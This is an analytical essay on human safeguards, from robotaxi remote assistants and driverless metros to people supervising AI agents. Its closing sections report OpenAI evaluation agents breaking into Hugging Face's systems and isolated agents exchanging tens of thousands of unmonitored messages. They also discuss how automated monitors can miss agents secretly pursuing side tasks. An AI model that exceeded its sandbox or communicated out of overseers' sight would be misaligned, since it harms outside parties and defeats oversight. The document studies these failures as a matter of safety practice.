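When a human safeguard fails, the person nearest the machine is easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, because the blame falls on an operator who had little control over the failure.

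The aftermath of Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had not chosen to switch off the Volvo's braking or to work without a second operator. But she could have watched the road, and the NTSB's estimate suggests that this would probably have been enough. She therefore bears some of the blame, though Elish's idea explains why it would be wrong to blame her alone.

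A common reply to Elish is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from relying on automated advice when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

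This is a good reason to name a responsible person, if that person can do what the role demands. Holding people accountable doesn't give them two more seconds to react, and it works poorly if nobody checks what they do. Uber's operator already risked dismissal for using her phone, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of her before the crash.

Companies should also name someone who controls the operators' working conditions. At Uber, no manager's sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads, and the head of operations covered safety among other duties. A named manager who had to defend the move to one operator might have asked for more evidence first. Operators would still have to watch the road, but the manager who decided how hard that job was would bear some of the responsibility.

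### When a human safeguard deserves credit

A safety case should count on a person only under these conditions:

- The developer states which failures the person should catch and how she will detect them. The sign must not come only from the part that has failed. An operator can see a misclassified pedestrian through the windscreen, but she may have no way to detect a faulty pressure sensor inside a tank.
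- There is enough time. The interval between the first clear sign and the last useful action has to be longer than ordinary staff need when they are surprised.
- Somebody has measured how often people succeed, by staging faults without warning during normal shifts. By the rule of three, catching all of 30 staged faults supports a claim that staff catch about 90% or more, and a claim of 99% requires about 300 successes in a row. Frequent staged faults also keep people more alert than real ones would, so even these figures may be optimistic.
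- The staff practise taking over, including for faults that they have not seen before.
- A supervisor regularly checks that they are doing the job, and they can stop the system without being punished for a false alarm.
- The person is an addition to the automatic protections. If a developer switches off emergency braking because an operator is present, she has to make up for the lost braking before she adds any safety.

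If any of these conditions is missing, the developer can still keep a person, but should show that the system is safe enough without relying on that person. Uber could not have shown this in March 2018, when its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk and would not brake hard to make a collision less severe.

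## Whether the human role shrinks as a system matures

After the Tempe crash, Uber resumed testing with two people in each car. Other companies now carry passengers in cars with no employee on board, so robotaxis are a good test of two views about how the human role changes as an autonomous system improves.

On one view, the human role is temporary, and people support a system while it is unproven and leave as evidence of its reliability accumulates. With a self-driving car, for example, an employee would first sit in the car, later help it from an office, and eventually not be needed.

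Some argue that the human role lasts, with people moving to other tasks rather than leaving as a system matures. Bradshaw and colleagues take this position in their paper on the seven myths of autonomous systems. David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, argues for it in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), using deep-sea vehicles, airliners, military drones and Mars rovers as cases. He rejects the idea that machines naturally progress from human operation through remote control to full autonomy. In a small recent example, the trucking company Aurora has retrained some of the drivers who used to ride in its trucks to work as remote assistants (Interiano 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

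| | Temporary view | Lasting view |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | Staff per vehicle fall towards zero, and eventually total staff fall too | Staff per vehicle fall and then level off, while total staff grow with the fleet |
| Kinds of task | The same tasks, less and less often | New tasks appear, such as recovering stopped cars |
| Skill | The company needs less of it each year | The company needs different skills, some of them rarer than driving |

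A fall in staff per vehicle is consistent, at least at first, with both the view that the human role shrinks as a system matures and the view that it lasts. The second view is also hard to refute if its defenders can count everyone who touches the vehicle, including cleaners. A fairer test is whether anyone still performs particular functions, such as watching the road.

### Why a driverless car can have remote staff

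The engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. The top three differ mainly in what happens when the automation reaches its limits:

- Level 3: the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when the system requests it.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city in ordinary weather, and deals with its own failures, so nobody has to be ready to drive.
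- Level 5: the car can drive itself anywhere that a competent person could.

Robotaxis that run without a safety driver are meant to be level 4. The level describes who drives, so a level 4 car may still need people for other things. J3016 also distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the car information or advice, from remote driving, in which that person steers or brakes. A remote assistant might suggest a path around a fallen branch, and the car then checks whether the path is safe and steers itself. Calling such a car "driverless" is accurate even if it would have stayed behind the branch without the advice.

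Whether a car counts as level 4 also depends on what it does while waiting for an answer. A level 4 system must be able to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith accepts a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches this condition while it waits. The doubtful case is a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition.

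The companies also say their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward Markey, which investigated remote assistance in 2026, says an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If a car sometimes acts on bad advice, the remote assistant is part of its safety system, and the developer has to test the assistant's work as carefully as the software.

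### Staffing at Waymo, Tesla and Zoox

In February 2026, Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. The table combines later reports with the answers from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, which all carry passengers.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in the car | None in its driverless service | None in much of its Texas service, but a safety driver in every San Francisco Bay Area car | None in its purpose-built robotaxis |
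| Remote staff | About 70 on duty for just over 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 | Two centres, with staff numbers undisclosed | More than one US centre, with staff numbers undisclosed |
| Requests for help | Undisclosed, but falling per mile according to Waymo | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Remote driving | None, apart from a 2 mph tool unused outside training | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | None |
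| Recovery of stopped cars | Staff retrieve the car or arrange towing, and police or firefighters sometimes move it | Remote operators, then field staff or first responders | Undisclosed |

The role of the person in the car has shrunk the most. When Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (August 2026) reported that the fleet appeared to be running without supervision. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla has since opened Cybercab rides to the public in Austin and Dallas. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could do very little in it.

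The change did not happen everywhere. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that California's rules still require a safety driver in Tesla's Bay Area cars, and that the service mostly avoids motorways and the more complex parts of cities. Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026. Waymo said in February that its cars drove more than 4 million unsupervised miles every week, so Tesla's total was about half a week of Waymo's driving.

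By Waymo's figures, the driving itself also now takes much less labour. Having 3,000 conventional taxis on the road at once would take 3,000 drivers, while Waymo had 70 remote assistants on duty for the same number of cars, about 2% as many. Human Progress, a website that publishes evidence of improving living standards, takes this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of driving themselves. The low ratio does rule out continuous remote driving, since nobody can steer 43 cars at once, but it does not show that the fleet could operate without the assistants. An office tower may need its lift engineer for only a few hours a month and still be unusable without one.

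A staffing ratio also isn't always a good measure of how many operators a system needs. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs, and later relaxed the rule. A company that hired fewer operators after the change might have had the same software as before.

The frequency of requests would be better evidence, but in its letter to Markey, Waymo treats it as a trade secret. The company says only that improvements have materially reduced requests per mile, that it expects this to continue, and that staffing will change accordingly. This applies the view that the human role is temporary to remote assistance. Waymo adds that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers, so the raw number of requests would overstate the cars' dependence on people.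 A more useful figure would be how often per thousand miles a car cannot continue until a person replies, but none of the three companies publishes it.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, gave Markey a rare breakdown of its remote interactions. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 but only about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These shares do not show whether the total fell. Suppose there were 100 requests per thousand miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, the total is now between 10 and 11, but if they grew to 94, it is still 100. The first case would support the view that the human role is temporary, while the second would mean that people had moved to different problems.

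Requests also differ in the skill they need. Waymo's simpler ones include checking whether a car is clean or still occupied. About half of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, through contractors. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that no other company in Markey's inquiry uses overseas staff. Waymo's more difficult work goes to an Event Response Team in the United States, which handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Remote work has therefore split into routine checks and specialised emergency work, neither of which is much like driving a taxi.

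Tesla's remote operators still do some of the driving. When other measures have failed, they may take control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, so that it need not wait for someone to come and move it. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări* reports that 5 of the 36 incidents Tesla had reported for its robotaxis happened while a remote operator was in control. One car hit a construction barrier at about 9 mph, and two others touched obstacles at 1 mph or less. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving. The operators probably get the hardest manoeuvres, because the software has already failed to free the car, and they have to judge narrow gaps through cameras.

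### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, when its fleet was much smaller.

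Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detected the first dark signals, and its cars had no notable difficulty with them |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own depots had lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed down |
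| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service and began parking or recalling the remaining cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the Commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest.

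SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confused stops with cars. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Police or firefighters moved at least two cars themselves. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also slow to respond, and in one case city officials waited almost an hour.

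Simple arithmetic shows how a remote team that is usually more than adequate can fall so far behind. Waymo has not published the numbers needed to reconstruct the evening, so the example assumes the following:

- 300 cars are driving in the area.
- Each answer takes an assistant half a minute.
- On a normal day, each car needs an answer once an hour.
- In the power cut, each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, and stands still until it gets one.
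- The area has its proportional share of Waymo's assistants. At one for every 43 cars, that is seven.

On a normal day, the 300 cars need 300 answers an hour. These take 150 minutes of work, enough to occupy two and a half assistants, so seven can usually answer immediately.

In the power cut, the same cars would need the equivalent of about 27 assistants to avoid long waits. If *N* cars share *k* assistants who are always busy, each answer takes *s* minutes, and each car drives for *D* minutes between questions, then the average wait *W*, including the answer itself, is:

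*W* = *N* × *s* / *k* − *D*

Together, the assistants give *k*/*s* answers a minute, while each car requests help once every *D* + *W* minutes. In a steady state, the total rates of requests and answers must match, so *N* / (*D* + *W*) = *k* / *s*.

| Assistants available | Average wait for each car | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 minutes | 230 |
| 14 | 6 minutes | 160 |
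| 21 | 2 minutes | 90 |
| 35 | About half a minute | 27 |

(With 35 assistants some are idle, so the formula no longer applies and the wait is roughly the time it takes to answer.)

With seven assistants, more than three-quarters of the cars would be stopped at any moment, even though every car and assistant was working as designed. They would give 770 answers in the 55 minutes before the suspension. That is consistent with Waymo's 1,593 long stops over eleven hours, but the real waits may have been quite different. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars blocked traffic or how many remote assistants it had per car.

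Waymo's centres share work, so it could have borrowed assistants from other cities. But bringing in 20 more people within minutes is difficult, and keeping them on duty for a power cut that might come once in several years is expensive. It is cheaper to have the cars send fewer requests. If each car needed confirmation at only one dark signal in ten, it would send a request every 50 minutes of driving, and the work would occupy about three assistants. Waymo chose this kind of approach. Its staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars enough context to request confirmation less often, and an automatic alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

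Marking a whole district replaces many small decisions with one large one. A remote assistant who wrongly tells one car to go affects one crossroads, but someone who wrongly marks a district, or forgets to remove the mark when the lights come back, affects every car there. People spend fewer hours on the work, but their mistakes have larger consequences. This is more consistent with a lasting human role than a temporary one.

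Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote centres. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks. The disruption may have made the delays worse, but Waymo's account is more convincing as the main explanation. Waymo says its cars are designed to find a place to pull over when they lose the connection, yet many stopped at crossroads, as they would if they were still connected and waiting for a reply. Nightfall may also have contributed, though Waymo doesn't mention it. The sun set just before five, about when the requests surged.

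Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports him. Waymo had known about the dark signals for five hours when the requests surged, and took almost another hour to suspend the service. But somebody had designed the software to wait for confirmation, without a limit suited to a large fleet, so the line between software and management is not very clear.

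Zoox described a rule to Markey that might have helped. The company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more, transfers work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. Under such a rule, the number of available staff can limit the number of cars in service, even if nobody is driving them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, argued more broadly that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote support.

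### Unattended metros

Robotaxi companies have had only a few years to reduce their staff, but some metros have run without drivers for more than four decades. Kobe in Japan opened an unattended line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. By 2018 there were 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, with just over 1,000 kilometres of track.

Unattended metros have a much easier driving task. Trains run on fixed rails, a central system keeps them apart, and fences or platform doors keep most people off the track. If every human role were temporary, these metros should by now have hardly any staff.

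Unattended metro lines have fewer staff than conventional ones, but still a considerable number. Cohen, Barron and colleagues estimated in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (2015) that unattended operation can reduce a line's staff by 30% to 70%. Wage costs may fall by less, because some operators pay the remaining staff more.

Copenhagen's metro, which opened in 2002, shows what some of the remaining people do. When it had two lines and 34 trains, four or five people worked in the control room at a time. Two watched the train control system, one handled passenger information, and one looked after the power supply and other equipment. Technicians were on call for repairs. Stewards at the stations and on most trains helped passengers, checked tickets and assisted in emergencies.

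That is one controller for every seven or eight trains, compared with one remote assistant for every 43 Waymo cars. The figures are not directly comparable, because a train carries far more people than a car, and controllers watch continuously while Waymo's assistants wait for requests. A control room is evidently still needed even when the driving is easy, because trains share track and power, and passengers fall ill, hold doors open and ask questions.

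Driverless railways also still need maintenance staff, because wheels, rails and motors wear out whether or not a driver is on board. Platform doors add thousands of moving parts to inspect. An unattended train has no driver to report a strange noise from the brakes, so the operator needs either sensors or more frequent inspections. Comparable figures for maintenance staff are scarce, so it is hard to say how much of the saving on drivers goes to the extra maintenance.

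Paris is the clearest example of people moving to other work. When its transport operator automated line 1, one of the city's busiest, in 2011 and 2012, it moved the line's drivers to other lines and jobs instead of dismissing them. But the view that the human role lasts is about the functions people perform for a system, not whether they stay employed, and the function of driving disappeared almost entirely from line 1.

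Even on a closed track, a mature automated system can still have many vehicles that need people at once. Vancouver's SkyTrain had run without drivers for nearly 30 years when it shut down twice in one week in July 2014, once after a computer failure and once after an electrician accidentally cut the power to the control centre. Passengers forced doors open and walked along the tracks. Staff had to reach the stopped trains and restart them individually, which took hours.

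### Fleet size and the open road

Comparing metros with robotaxis helps separate the effects of an open setting from those of fleet size. Open roads raise questions that fenced tracks do not, such as whether a police officer is waving a car forward or whether a lane is really closed. This is why Waymo's assistants interpret scenes, while Copenhagen's controllers mostly manage traffic, equipment and passengers. On an open road, a stopped robotaxi can also block an ambulance, and recovering it may involve people who do not work for the company. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to handle its cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars, which shifts some of the human role to publicly paid workers.

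A larger fleet needs fewer remote staff per car, even if the software never improves. Call-centre planners often estimate staffing as *a* + 2√*a*, where *a* is the average number of people busy at one time. The second term covers random peaks and grows more slowly than the workload. In the normal-day example, 300 cars keep an average of 2.5 assistants busy, so the company needs about six, or one for every 50 cars. With 3,000 cars, 25 are busy on average and the company needs 35, or one for every 86 cars. An outsider might wrongly conclude from this that the software had improved.

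The extra efficiency depends on requests arriving independently, but in a power cut they arrive together. A larger fleet in one city then produces a larger surge, and each stopped car may hold up others. As a fleet grows, it therefore needs fewer staff per car on ordinary days but has a greater need for people who can handle a rare bad day. Waymo has a team of incident managers on duty at all hours and can call on more than 100 specialists in a serious incident, resources that a company testing five cars would have little use for.

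For robotaxis, the in-car safety monitor fits the temporary view well. Where Waymo, Tesla and Zoox run driverless services, nobody sits in the car to watch the road, and the remote assistants who answer requests are far too few to do so. People now make routine judgments about the road from an office instead of the driver's seat. Incident management, recovery and training for first responders have grown, although no company publishes enough to show by how much. Depot work has probably grown too. Waymo lists mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security staff among the local jobs it supports, and says that remote assistants are a relatively small part of its workforce. A conventional taxi driver does some of this work between fares, so part of the growth comes from dividing the driver's old job among specialists.

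Remote assistance is the hardest role to classify as shrinking or permanent. If Waymo is right, its share of the work per mile has fallen, but experience with the metros suggests that a fleet carrying the public will keep some kind of control room. Regulators' records do not yet show how large that room will be. The California Public Utilities Commission noted, in a decision on what companies must report, that its earlier rules did not require detailed information about stoppages. Companies now have to report them, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures and released the December total as an exception.

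Waymo's growth plans could show fairly soon whether remote assistance is temporary. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 remote assistants on duty. If Waymo still had only 70, each would cover almost 290 cars, and the work per car would have to fall by up to 85%, depending on how much more efficiently a larger fleet uses its assistants. A total near 70 would be strong evidence that remote assistance is temporary, provided the cars did not wait longer for answers or block more streets.

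## People in the testing and supervision of AI agents

Waymo's remote assistants mostly wait for a car to request help, and many programmers and researchers now supervise AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. It receives a goal in ordinary language, plans, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until the task seems finished or it needs to ask a question. An agent told to find out why a program is slow might run the program, study the timings, rewrite one function and run the tests, without anyone choosing those steps. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe such abilities as planning, using tools and working autonomously towards goals over extended periods.

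Claims that an AI agent can work for hours usually refer to how long the task would take a skilled person, so the agent may finish in minutes or run all night. The figure also depends on the success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the length of task it completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes. Newer models do much better, but at a 50% success rate a person still has to find out which tasks failed.

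### Measuring the work that agents do

Researchers and companies have measured agents' contribution to AI research in different ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) analyses how the company's researchers use coding agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its model Claude. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

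| | OpenAI | Anthropic's index | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often tasks succeed, and how often a person steps in | The share of research work at each level of automation | Whether the finished research is good enough |
| Who did the rating | An AI classifier | Anthropic's own models | The original authors of the research |
| Main result | People intervened in over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Claude "leads" 26% of the work | The authors rejected both results |
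| What people did | Set the tasks and stepped in | Gave a general instruction and supervised | Judged the results |

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People also set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

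People also had to steer the agents during their work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* highlights the finding that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours required at least one intervention. This figure covers only tasks that succeeded. If agents attempt 100 such tasks and succeed at 60, but people intervene in 33 of those 60, the success rate is 60%, while the agents completed only 27% of the tasks without help. The figure also does not distinguish between interventions to correct an agent's mistake and those made because a researcher had a better idea.

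OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* treats this as a measure of how much work people hand to agents, rather than how many researchers the agents could replace. That reading is sensible, because an agent that spends eight hours on the wrong problem still counts as a full workday.

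High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence that people still do it. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. An agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore make up a small share of the tokens even if agents did a lot of it.

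Anthropic's index uses a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines AL3 as the level at which AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

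Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records. The index probably misses some human work, because a researcher who spends an hour checking an agent's result and finds nothing wrong may not write anything about it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

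OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can both be correct. If an agent did eight hours' worth of work from one instruction and needed one correction, OpenAI would count an intervention, and Anthropic might still say that the agent led the work.

Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test, because people who knew the subject judged the research itself. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, because authors who would accept half of all such results would still reject both a quarter of the time. Authors may also judge more harshly when somebody else answers their own question. Still, the study suggests that agents can build and run an experiment but cannot yet reliably tell whether it answers the question.

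### Approving actions and interrupting them

A coding agent can ask its user to approve each action, or it can carry on until the user interrupts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how users supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work on one instruction) compared with 5% for new users.

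Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more. A different way of supervising would explain both changes, while greater confidence could explain only the first. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one. If she lets the agent run, she has to watch its progress and stop it when it goes wrong.

Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which it gets wrong more often, and people who never came to trust it may have stopped using it. The study also cannot show whether the remaining users' trust is calibrated, because nobody knows how many mistakes they missed. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns may be catching nearly every serious mistake or only half.

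Interrupting an agent works well for mistakes that the user can undo, such as a badly rewritten function, but it does not help once the agent has deleted the only copy of a file or emailed a customer. Requiring approval in advance is better for such actions, if requests are rare enough for people to read them. A user who has approved 199 harmless requests in a day will probably approve a harmful 200th. It therefore makes sense to let an agent edit files freely but require approval before it deletes or sends anything.

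Agents also stop on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than its users interrupted it. These pauses reduce how much people have to watch the agent, but an agent that misreads its instructions without detecting that anything is unclear will carry on.

Supervising an agent takes skills that people may lose by delegating. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, describes Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers. They said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. Many worried about losing deeper coding skills, including the ability to criticise code, which they need to notice an agent's mistakes. The survey did not test their skills, but Bainbridge had the same concern about plant operators.

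### Review capacity

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code added to the company's software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review had become the bottleneck. A July 2026 paper by He et al., *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, names the same problem in its title.

Anthropic compares the situation to Amdahl's law, which engineers originally used for computers. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

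1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose an engineer spends three hours writing each change to a program and two hours reviewing it, so she finishes eight changes in a 40-hour week. An agent then makes the writing ten times faster. Here *f* is 0.6 and *s* is 10, so she works about 2.2 times as fast and finishes about 17 changes. She now spends 35 of her 40 hours reviewing. Even if the writing took no time, she could finish only 20 changes a week.

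The easiest way to exceed that limit is to review less carefully. To finish 40 changes a week, she would have to cut each review from two hours to 42 minutes. Her manager might not notice for months, because most of the checks she skipped would have found nothing.

Software can do some of the reviewing. The Next Web reports that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind Anthropic's past incidents. Those bugs had presumably already got past human reviewers, so catching a third of them would be an improvement on human review alone. But the figure leaves out bugs that people caught and the software would have missed, so it supports adding automated review more strongly than replacing people with it.

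Limited review capacity has not prevented AI research from speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the study's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

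Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That is much more than the doubling METR measured in the models. The employees may have overestimated their gains, or they may have saved time on some tasks but then had to wait for others, such as reviews or experiments. Informal polls and interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations.

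### What people missed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

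Evidently nobody was following these exchanges as they happened. The people running the evaluation may have assumed that the agents were isolated and so would have no messages to read. They could have checked this assumption with an alarm triggered by any communication.

The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause. An evaluation can produce a score without anyone watching, but the score does not show what the system did outside the task.

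OpenAI then shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with more restrictions. Staff attacked the research environments to find weaknesses and extended monitoring to more of the agents' activity. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as their developers intend. Software probably does most of the added monitoring, but people acted as approvers when they decided what to stop and when to resume.

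A decision to stop one kind of AI work may do little to reduce the total. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers used more for other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. The total amount of training and experimentation therefore hardly fell. The restriction may still have made the research safer, since it applied to the model that worried OpenAI most.

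### Automated monitors and graders

AI companies already use software for most of their monitoring of agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an online monitor checked each action before the agent could take it. That month, the monitor blocked a little over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

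People could not have done this by hand, because a billion decisions at one second each would take about 1,600 people a month of full-time work.

An offline monitor examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach human reviewers. Business Today reports that the monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so roughly one transcript in every one to two million reaches a person.

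These figures show how the work is divided, but not how well the monitors perform. A monitor might block few actions because the agents seldom do anything wrong, or because it misses most of what they do wrong. People could read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag, but a sample of practical size cannot rule out rare problems. By the rule of three, if 300 transcripts contain no problems, the true problem rate could still be as high as 1%. At 50 million transcripts a week, that could mean 500,000 transcripts with problems. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, people would have to read 300,000 transcripts and find no problems.

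Staged faults are a more efficient test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model worked on a software task and a second model had to flag whether the first was also pursuing a different task. The second model's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. When a company has a new model stronger than any it has had before, its older monitors may be too weak to monitor it, and a second copy of the new model may overlook the same things as the first.

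Automated graders, which rate finished work, are easier to check. Some tasks have a definite answer that a grader can use, such as whether a program passes its tests. For others, a company can have people rate a few hundred of the sessions the grader rated and compare the results. It also needs to keep using the same grader. If OpenAI had replaced its classifier with a more lenient one in April, success rates would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

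Software monitors and graders can read most of the record in place of people, often more consistently. They are a poor substitute when it is unclear what counts as success, as in the research that Kirgis and colleagues studied. People must also decide what counts as suspicious, stage the faults, and investigate the cases that the software refers to them. A company with 30,000 agents but only enough staff to investigate 50 cases a week would be tempted to set its threshold so that the software flagged only 50.

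### Outside evaluators

A company that evaluates and monitors its own model has an incentive to reach convenient conclusions, so outside evaluators can be valuable even when they have less information. In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and partly because METR's own research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

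For its November assessment, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It found that people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Lorica points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, so "twice as fast" is imprecise.

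METR checked Anthropic's August risk report against the private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which readers could not have discovered from that report alone.

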